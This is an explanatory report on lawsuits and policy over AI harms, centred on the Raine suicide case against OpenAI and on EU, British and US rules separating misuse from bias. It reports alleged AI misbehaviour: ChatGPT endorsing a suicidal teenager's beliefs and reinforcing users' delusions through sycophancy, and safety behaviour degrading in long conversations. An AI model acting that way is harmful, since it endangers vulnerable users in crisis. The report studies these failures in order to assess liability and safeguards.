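OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Carrier Management (2025), the company said the model had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that people he had turned to for help ignored him. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that, in OpenAI's account, he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the model's warnings.

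Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the answer disturbing. He said OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

Both sides' figures could be right. The family's lawyers counted 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, about six times as many as Adam made. If OpenAI's count is also accurate, ChatGPT directed him to help roughly once for every dozen times it mentioned suicide. The case depends on what it wrote the rest of the time. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the family's original complaint quoted the chats selectively. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check either account in full.

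The case doesn't fit either of the usual categories well. Adam may have used ChatGPT to cause harm against OpenAI's wishes, which meets the literal definition of misuse, but that definition was made for people like the fraudster, who harm someone else. The case isn't clearly an output harm either, because information can be dangerous to a suicidal person without being biased or false. Parasuraman and Riley's older terms fit better. In those terms, OpenAI accuses Adam of something like misuse, meaning over-reliance, and his parents accuse OpenAI of something like abuse, meaning careless automation.

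### When misuse excuses a manufacturer

In product liability law, misuse means using a product in a way its maker didn't intend, even if the user means no harm. Someone who stands on a dining chair to change a light bulb is misusing the chair. If it collapses, the manufacturer can't escape liability just by saying that chairs are for sitting on, because chair makers know that people stand on them.

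In California, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The family has to show that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect was a substantial factor in Adam's death. A design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in any foreseeable use, or if its risks outweigh its benefits.
2. To defeat the claim through misuse, OpenAI has to prove that Adam's use was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it.
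3. If his use was foreseeable but careless, the jury can assign him part of the fault. This reduces the compensation without ending the claim.

Foreseeability matters because the manufacturer can usually prevent a predictable accident more easily than the user can. If foreseeability didn't matter, a company could avoid responsibility for a dangerous design by printing a long list of forbidden uses.

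OpenAI will probably struggle to show that Adam's use was unforeseeable. The Model Spec included instructions for ChatGPT on what to do when users discuss suicide, and OpenAI's moderation software had a category for self-harm. The terms of use also count against the company here, since it is unlikely to have banned a use it didn't expect. The terms may help OpenAI more at the third step, although California often lets minors cancel contracts.

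OpenAI has a better argument about causation. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between an earlier wrong and the death, though they recognise exceptions. Adam's history of suicidal thoughts would support that argument. The family can reply that a person already at risk is exactly who a safeguard should protect, and that ChatGPT increased the danger to him.

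Strict product liability also applies only to products, and OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the family would lose its strict liability claims but could still pursue negligence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a court treated another company's chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features, but that decision doesn't bind the California court.

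Another difficulty, according to National Law Review, is that developers often can't trace a particular answer to specific programming, so it may be hard to identify a defect or a safer alternative design. The Raines have partly avoided this problem by attacking choices that OpenAI made and could reverse, such as the memory feature and the instruction not to quit.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, could give OpenAI a separate defence. It generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a forum user posts a message encouraging suicide, the law normally protects the forum's owner. But ChatGPT writes its own replies, so several plaintiffs argue that Section 230 doesn't apply (Aesop Academy, 2026). A defendant could answer that the model learned from other people's text and was responding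 to the user's words. National Law Review considers this defence highly unlikely to succeed, though the question remains unsettled.

The plaintiffs also cite a 2025 California law that stops AI companies from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law rules out the kind of argument that the Canadian tribunal rejected in Air Canada's case. OpenAI can still dispute whether ChatGPT caused the death.

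### Where the case stands

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court grouped the Raines' suit with 11 others in his *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*. OpenAI supported the grouping and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over, so the family lost the lead it had gained by suing first.

That judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, and that whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question. The Raines had no reported trial date or ruling on their claims.

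Several of the other suits also concern suicide. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Like the Raines, they rely on product liability.

### Sycophancy and long conversations

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users by agreeing with them. It can arise from training on human feedback, which rewards the agreeable answers people tend to prefer. Agreement that does little damage when someone is choosing a holiday is dangerous when he believes his life is worthless. A model can endorse that belief without getting any fact wrong. Teaching it to abstain when it lacks information could reduce false medical advice, but wouldn't prevent it from endorsing such a belief.

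On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. It explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

One likely reason is that a model computes each reply from the conversation so far. If most of its safety training used short examples, a conversation with hundreds of messages is very different from anything in that training. The conversation also includes the model's earlier replies, so once the model starts to sound like an understanding friend, it tends to continue.

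The family's lawyers cite test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o had scored 100% in single-prompt tests but scored 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The newer, multi-turn test may also have used harder requests, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. Still, a developer who saw only the first score would have had no reason to look for the problem that was obvious from the second.

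Even a very reliable model can fail somewhere in a long exchange. According to the lawyers, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm. Suppose a model replies safely to 99.9% of such messages and each reply is independent of the others. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in 377 is

1 − 0.999³⁷⁷ ≈ 0.31.

If it replies safely only 99% of the time, the chance is about 98%. Real replies aren't independent, because one bad answer becomes part of the text that shapes the next. The calculation resembles the one for an attacker who keeps trying to get past a classifier, but someone in distress may keep returning to a subject without trying to bypass any safeguard.

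The same flags could have supported a different safeguard if they had been counted across the account, which would have shown the trend. The number of flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, and 23 messages received a risk score above 90%. Yet the last photograph Adam uploaded scored zero, because software that assesses one item at a time can miss a risk that is clear from the whole conversation.

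Developers already monitor accounts this way for signs of biological misuse, and innocent virologists can trigger many flags. A novelist writing about suicide could also trigger many. But OpenAI could respond with a human review or an offer of help instead of a ban, so a false alarm would do less damage.

A single refusal blocks one answer, but the person is still in distress and can ask again in different words. If OpenAI is right that Adam disguised his intentions, ChatGPT needed to interpret his later questions in light of what he had already told it. The family's lawyers say that under the Model Spec, it was instead supposed to "assume best intentions". Safe-completion training could help by teaching a model to withhold dangerous details whatever reason the user gives, but a model judged one answer at a time might still gradually encourage self-harm.

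### OpenAI's later changes

After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls that limit how teenagers can use ChatGPT and can alert parents when a child appears to be in distress. It also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, according to TechSpot, though it relaxed some mental health restrictions a month later.

The family's lawyers call the changes superficial. They point out that parents have to find the controls and switch them on, and that in October 2025 OpenAI still didn't verify users' ages. They also cite a *Washington Post* reporter who got around the controls within minutes. This is good evidence that a determined teenager could do the same, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT responds to a teenager in crisis who leaves the controls on.

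A later suit bears more directly on that question. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, months after OpenAI made these changes. His father alleges that a conversation with ChatGPT about Stoic philosophy turned to dark ideas about life and death. When Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT allegedly did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. If the allegations are true, the newer safeguards failed at least once in the kind of long, personal conversation where they were most needed.

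One case can't show how often they fail. The ChatGPT Health study that Scott Winters's lawyers cite also had discouraging results for crisis alerts, but it tested written scenarios. A better test would run old and new versions through hundreds of long conversations and count how many contained any harmful reply. GPT-4o's 73.5% is a rough baseline.

In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended an alternative to either continuing or ending the conversation. ChatGPT would respond to suicidal thoughts by saying that it isn't human and can't provide the support the person needs, then direct the user to someone they trust or, in the US, to the 988 crisis line. The Raines' lawyers favour this approach. It would still have to work the hundredth time as well as the first, and someone should test whether people seek help after receiving the message.

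### When the user harms somebody else

Other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over violence by its users. The family of a man killed in the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 brought eight claims in federal court, including negligent entrustment. That claim traditionally applies to someone who gives a dangerous object to a person they should know is unfit to have it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. Its success depends heavily on what OpenAI knew about the user.

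In Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. In response to a free-speech defence, the victim's widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

If the plaintiff is right, OpenAI had more warning in a stalking case. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) also begins with a claim of negligent entrustment. The anonymous plaintiff says ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him write fake psychological reports to humiliate her. OpenAI's safety system had allegedly flagged him for "mass casualty weapons", but a human reviewer restored his account. She then reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took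 no further action, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. In April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing on 6 May.

The allegations about a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, go further. Edelson PC (2026), which has filed seven lawsuits for affected families, says that a safety team reviewed the attacker's account eight months before the shooting and urged OpenAI's leaders to tell the police. The leaders allegedly closed the account without telling the police, and the attacker opened another. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't alert the police, and Altman has apologised.

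These victims weren't ChatGPT users, so OpenAI can't blame them for how they used it or hold them to its terms of use. It can blame the attackers, whose crimes were plainly misuse. But as with Grok, the company may still have failed to take reasonable care even if an attacker is guilty, especially if its own staff had recognised the threat.

The right safeguard also depends on who is in danger. Locking the stalker's account at least stops ChatGPT from helping him, and his former girlfriend loses nothing. Locking Adam's account would have stopped the harmful replies, but it could also have left him alone or sent him to another chatbot. He needed the system to connect him with a person who could help, which is easier in one respect because the person in danger is already in the conversation. Protecting a potential victim of violence may mean telling the police about a user's private chats,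 sometimes because of a false alarm.

Some cases involve danger to both the user and other people. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions for months. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that a suit over the deaths could not be dismissed just because a similar one was under way in California's courts, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A safeguard that checked for only one of these dangers would have missed the other.

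### The state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They coordinated the suits and used many of the same passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had brought a similar suit in June, so courts in nine states may reach different conclusions about the same company.

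The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. Their examples of harm include encouragement of suicide, help with violence, dangerous medical advice and the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They also say that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

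These examples combine misuse, output harm and misalignment, which would need very different technical remedies. They can go in one lawsuit because the states' main claim concerns what OpenAI told the public. A state may be able to prove that the company misled parents about ChatGPT's safety without establishing whether any particular teenager misused it.

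## How European, British and American policy divides the two harms

The states suing OpenAI combined misuse, output harm and misalignment in one claim about what the company told the public. Governments that write rules in advance tend to separate these harms and have recently given priority to misuse. In July 2026 the European Union amended its main AI law to ban systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The same amendment postponed the rules meant to catch biased hiring and credit systems. Britain had already dropped bias from its AI testing institute's work, and the US government had begun to treat bias mainly as political slant.

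### Three instruments in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices. It classes systems that affect important decisions about people as "high-risk" and gives their developers a long list of duties. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. The Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

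The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban and delayed the high-risk duties. The European Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *AI Act*. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, explains that legislators split the regulation from a larger package so that it could take effect before the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. It took effect six days before that date.

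| Instrument | What it covers | What developers must do | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Keep them off the market, or add adequate safeguards if the system has another purpose | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| High-risk duties | Systems used in hiring, credit, education and similar areas | Manage risks, check data for bias, test accuracy, allow human oversight | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
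| Duties on models with systemic risk | The most capable general-purpose models | Test against attackers, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

For a large company, the maximum fine is either a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a yearly turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €140 million for selling a banned image generator, but no more than €60 million for failing to check a hiring system's data for bias.

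The Act also bans social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Organisations that do these things are often using the system for the purpose the developer sold it for, not misusing it as a hostile user would. A legal ban can therefore reach some of the powerful actors Shlegeris worries about.

### What the ban on sexual images covers

A developer can break the new ban by selling a system whose purpose is to make the forbidden material, or by selling a general system without reasonable and adequate safeguards when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of that system. The safeguards must reliably prevent that outcome, and the developer must correct any misuse that it observes or others report.

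The European Union's list of measures that could count includes cleaning the training data, training models to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abusive accounts. These measures should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. A single obscure jailbreak wouldn't necessarily put a developer in breach, because the outcome has to be reproducible and foreseeable. But a developer who learns of the jailbreak and does nothing is in a much weaker position.

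Someone who tests these safeguards may commit a crime if they get a model to produce child sexual abuse material. The regulation allows for such tests where national law provides a defence.

The rule is narrower for an organisation using the system, which breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the material. An accidental image doesn't count. Under the same article, whether the developer of a general system breaks the ban depends on its precautions.

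The ban may not apply to ordinary people, because the AI Act's duties on users don't cover purely personal use. Criminal law therefore governs cases such as a teenager making a nude image of a classmate. The ban makes such images harder to produce by putting obligations on whoever supplies the tool.

The "nudifier" ban also covers less than its popular name might suggest. For adults, it applies only to images that realistically show intimate parts or sexual activity, and it expressly excludes partial nudity where intimate parts stay covered. Many of the pictures that Grok posted in early 2026 showed people in bikinis or underwear, so a similar flood of images could be largely legal under this rule.

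Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), writing for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch in *Addition to the AI Act*, welcomed the ban but wanted it drafted carefully so that it wouldn't cover legitimate uses. The final text exempts medical imaging and clothes try-on apps that expose no intimate parts or have the person's explicit consent. A company that sells a tool for making intimate images with consent needs a reliable way to collect and prove that consent.

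### Planning for "reasonably foreseeable misuse"

The AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of a system outside its intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition doesn't require malice, so it covers both a man who uploads a colleague's photograph to generate a nude image of her and an employer who uses a tool built to rank applicants for warehouse jobs to choose which managers to dismiss.

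This sense of misuse is broader than the usual one in AI research and closer to the one in product liability law. OpenAI's misuse defence in the Raine case also depends on whether the misuse was foreseeable. The EU applies a similar test before anyone is hurt. Developers of high-risk systems have to assess the risks of both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and developers of image generators have to build safeguards with foreseeable misuse in mind.

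A company accused under the ban therefore gains little by pointing out that "bad actors" made the images. If the requests were predictable, the company needed safeguards against them. It is harder to determine how much protection is adequate, especially for an open model that anyone can download and alter. The ban covers only outcomes that a user can reach "without requiring significant technical modification". Someone who retrains an open model to remove its safeguards has probably made such a modification, in which case the original developer would not be responsible for the result.

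### The first days of the ban

National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. The AI Office is solely responsible for AI systems built into very large online platforms, which should make it harder for a company to argue that neither the EU's platform rules nor its AI rules cover its chatbot.

On the day the EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping these apps off their services. It made the requests under the Digital Services Act, which already applied to those companies. The Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that users often find the apps through app stores and search engines.

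Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that most of the biggest nudifier sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten leading sites remained online that afternoon. The tenth, which appeared to have gone, was governed by Estonian law. According to the same article, the ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU.

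One afternoon is too short to test a law, but the Estonian case suggests a likely pattern. Companies within reach of EU courts have a reason to comply, whereas an anonymous site abroad may ignore a fine that nobody can collect. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) had warned about this two months earlier in *Targeted and Ignored*, which found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore, while the EU's strongest duties fall on the largest platforms. The researchers want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to share responsibility, since even offshore sites need these companies' services.

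For evidence, they searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in Parliament. The 50 include members whose names merely appeared in search results or on pages advertising a nudification tool. Manipulated images of eight members, all women, were online at the time. Eight cases are still serious, and the advertising pages show that someone expected customers to search for these women by name.

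Shultz and colleagues also note that the United States and Britain now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU has set no fixed deadline. A victim whose picture comes from an offshore site needs both the ban, which is meant to stop the image from being made, and removal, which helps after publication.

### Later duties for hiring and credit

The high-risk rules protect job applicants from biased CV scores in a different way. The developer of a hiring system must examine its training and testing data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess. The developer must also test the system, document its limits and design it so that a human can oversee it.

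These duties suit the problem much better than a filter on individual answers, because they require someone to look for patterns before anyone uses the system on applicants. Such testing might have caught the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found when they added a real company's details to the prompt, but only if the testers used equally realistic prompts.

The delay moved the start of the rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It could last much longer for some systems, because the rules will apply to a system put on the market before that date only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union specifies that the developer can keep selling copies of the unchanged system. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, but a private employer's system has no such deadline.

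The effect of the exemption for older systems depends on what counts as a significant change in design. Companies update AI products often, and replacing the language model inside a CV scorer could change its biases completely. If regulators count that as a significant change, few systems will stay exempt for long. If they don't, a developer has a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid any later change that would trigger the duties. The new ban has no such exemption.

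In the meantime, EU law still forbids employers to discriminate against applicants by race, sex, age, religion, disability or sexual orientation, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. But an applicant has to suspect discrimination before using that law, and the high-risk duties were supposed to produce the tests and documents that could reveal it.

### Permission to use sensitive data

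An employer has to know applicants' ethnicity to compare interview rates by ethnicity, but EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such information. The AI Act originally let only the developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 regulation, which is already in force, extends that permission to the organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems.

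To use this permission, the company has to show that it couldn't correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must also secure the sensitive data, restrict who can see them, keep them from other parties, record why they were necessary, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

The first condition may lead companies to use paired audits, which don't require applicants' real ethnicity but can miss bias that works through dialect or other clues in real applications. A company looking for that kind of bias has a stronger case that it needs data on applicants' real ethnicity.

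Small employers often have too few applicants to tell a real gap from chance. A software supplier could solve this by combining records from many employers, but the ban on sharing appears to stop employers from passing on applicants' ethnicity. The ban protects people's privacy but makes some discrimination harder to find.

Under the regulation, the permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category. An organisation that worries about being sued over what it finds can therefore decide not to look. Until December 2027, developers of high-risk hiring systems have much the same freedom under the AI Act.

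### The official reason for the delay

The EU says it delayed the rules because the technical standards weren't ready. A developer can't tell from a phrase such as "sufficiently representative" how many CVs to test, which groups to compare or how large a gap is acceptable. European standards bodies were supposed to supply more detailed methods, and a developer that followed them could presume that it had met the law. The standards bodies missed their original deadline in 2025. Many member states were also late in setting up supervisory authorities, and the EU concluded that starting on time would raise costs more than was justified.

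This argument is reasonable for bias. Chouldechova showed that standards of fairness can conflict, so a developer that chose one in 2026 might have had to rebuild its tests when the official methods appeared.

The ban went ahead even though guidance was missing. "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards are also open to interpretation, and the Commission published only draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Legislators accepted legal uncertainty for image generators that they wouldn't accept for hiring systems, although the high-risk rules do require far more paperwork from far more companies. The harm in a sexual image is obvious to anyone who sees it, and few companies wanted to defend their right to produce one.

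Business groups had pressed for the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations, saying the rules were unclear and overlapped. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped steer the text through Parliament, spoke in the debate of "pressing the pause button" and cutting red tape. The law firm White & Case tells its clients that the extra time doesn't materially reduce the work they will have to do.

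In November 2025 European Digital Rights and more than a hundred other organisations called the wider package a historic rollback of digital rights. A delay leaves people exposed to systems that the EU has classed as high-risk, and companies that prepared on time gain nothing over those that waited. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who also helped steer the text, replied in effect that it kept the Act's structure and gave companies legal certainty. He is right about the structure, but applicants rejected before December 2027 won't benefit from it.

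### Duties on the most capable models

General-purpose models come under a third set of rules. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model has to test it, including by attacking it as a malicious user might, and reduce any serious risks it could create across the EU. The European Commission (2026), which supervises these developers, gained its enforcement powers under the Act on 2 August 2026.

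A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to comply. It names four risks that they must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control over the model

The first two are mainly misuse, and the last is closest to misalignment. An early draft in 2024 also listed large-scale discrimination. Under the final code, developers should consider other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but the code doesn't specifically require them to assess discrimination.

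That leaves most of the testing for bias to companies that build hiring or credit systems on top of these models. They know how employers will use the product, which the model's developer may not. But if the bias comes from the underlying model, hundreds of companies may have to discover it separately, and they usually can't retrain the model or edit its activations.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

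Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, sometimes before their release. Its early work included testing for bias, such as whether a model's career advice changed with the social class of the person asking. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on the most serious risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

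Kyle presented this as a matter of emphasis. He said the institute's work wouldn't change, and that a sharper focus would protect the public from people who wanted to use AI against the country's institutions and way of life. There is a practical case for specialising, because testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon requires secret information and rare expertise, while a university can study how models score CVs without either.

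Michael Birtwistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He warned that the narrower approach could leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed.

Discrimination remained illegal after the change, because the institute was never a regulator. The Equality Act still applies to employers who use AI. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited several suppliers of recruitment tools in 2024. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations.

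Those audits show that another public body can do useful work on bias, but they covered finished recruitment products. The institute can examine a general model before thousands of companies build on it. Its staff, who are Britain's most skilled public testers, may now have access to a model with a serious hiring bias without having been instructed to look for it.

### The American order against "woke AI"

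The US government also moved resources towards misuse, but it kept "bias" as a concern and changed what the word covered. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order on the language models that federal agencies buy. The order cites the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the country's founders, when users asked for pictures of them.

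The order sets two principles. Models should be "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. They should also be ideologically neutral. Developers shouldn't intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that threatens reliable AI.

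The first principle overlaps with the case for abstention, since a model that flags uncertain answers is safer for patients as well as federal officials. The second wouldn't help a job applicant much, because it concerns slants that a developer adds on purpose, while the gaps in CV audits usually arise unintentionally. Some remedies for those gaps, such as adjusting a model to treat groups more equally, could even look like the deliberate intervention that the order condemns.

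In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance telling them to write the two principles into contracts for language models. The office also told agencies to ask suppliers for a way for users to report bad answers and for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training and limits. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The order applies only to what the government buys, but a developer is unlikely to train a completely separate model for one customer, so the principles may influence the models everyone else uses.

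Other measures weakened federal action on output harm more directly. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a group and intent need not be proved. Biased hiring models usually fall into this legal category. The federal agency for employment discrimination then moved to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints, which left more enforcement to private lawsuits such as the one against Workday. In another order in December 2025, Trump criticised Colorado's original AI law on the ground that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false results.

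Meanwhile, federal work on misuse continued. In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on the same day as the "woke AI" order, assigned the centre to evaluate the most capable models for such dangers. It proposed that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers, a safeguard that works even if an attacker already has instructions from a chatbot. The plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks.

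### Safety and ethics researchers

Researchers have argued for years about whether this order of priorities makes sense. Those who call their field AI safety have often concentrated on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, while those who work on AI ethics have studied discrimination, surveillance and other harms that people already suffer. The labels are loose, and many researchers work in both areas.

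The main argument for putting misuse first is severity. A successful biological attack could kill more people than any hiring system could harm, and it can't be reversed. Shah and colleagues use this reasoning when they leave ordinary mistakes out of their plan. Another argument is specialisation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on when it refers readers to other assessments for fairness and human rights. This division of work succeeds only if the bodies behind those assessments have comparable money, access and influence.

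In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did. They conclude that, at that pace, entrenched discrimination, inequality and similar harms matter far more than catastrophe. Their forecast looks less secure after the advances of 2026. But faster adoption would also expose more applicants and borrowers to biased systems, so the case for dealing with bias doesn't depend on that forecast.

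Roel Dobbe makes a different objection in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. He draws on the engineering of aircraft and other hazardous systems, where safety depends on how people, organisations and machines interact. On that view, a developer can't show that a model is safe by testing it in isolation, whether the danger is an attacker or a careless employer. This supports the EU's concept of foreseeable misuse, which makes developers consider how people will actually behave.

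Ethics researchers have also worried that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain, reported in the 2025 paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias, which still worried them more than catastrophe did. The result is reassuring about public opinion, but it doesn't show whether the same arguments distract governments, which have to choose how to use limited staff and budgets.

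The research is more clearly divided. In *Mind the Gap!*, another 2025 paper, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two. Some separation is natural, because a paired hiring audit and an attack on a classifier need different skills. It becomes a problem when the same training affects both harms. For example, training a model to refuse requests can hide its prejudices from a bias test or make it help one group less often than another.

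The European ban complicates the usual account of this dispute, in which safety is about future catastrophe and ethics is about present harm. Sexual deepfakes hurt people now, mostly women, and the EU acted on them within a year of the Grok scandal. Biased hiring systems also hurt people now, but the rules on them will arrive at least a year later, so the timing of the harm alone doesn't explain the difference. A woman can recognise a fake nude picture of herself and complain, but an applicant who loses an interview because of a skewed score usually never finds out.
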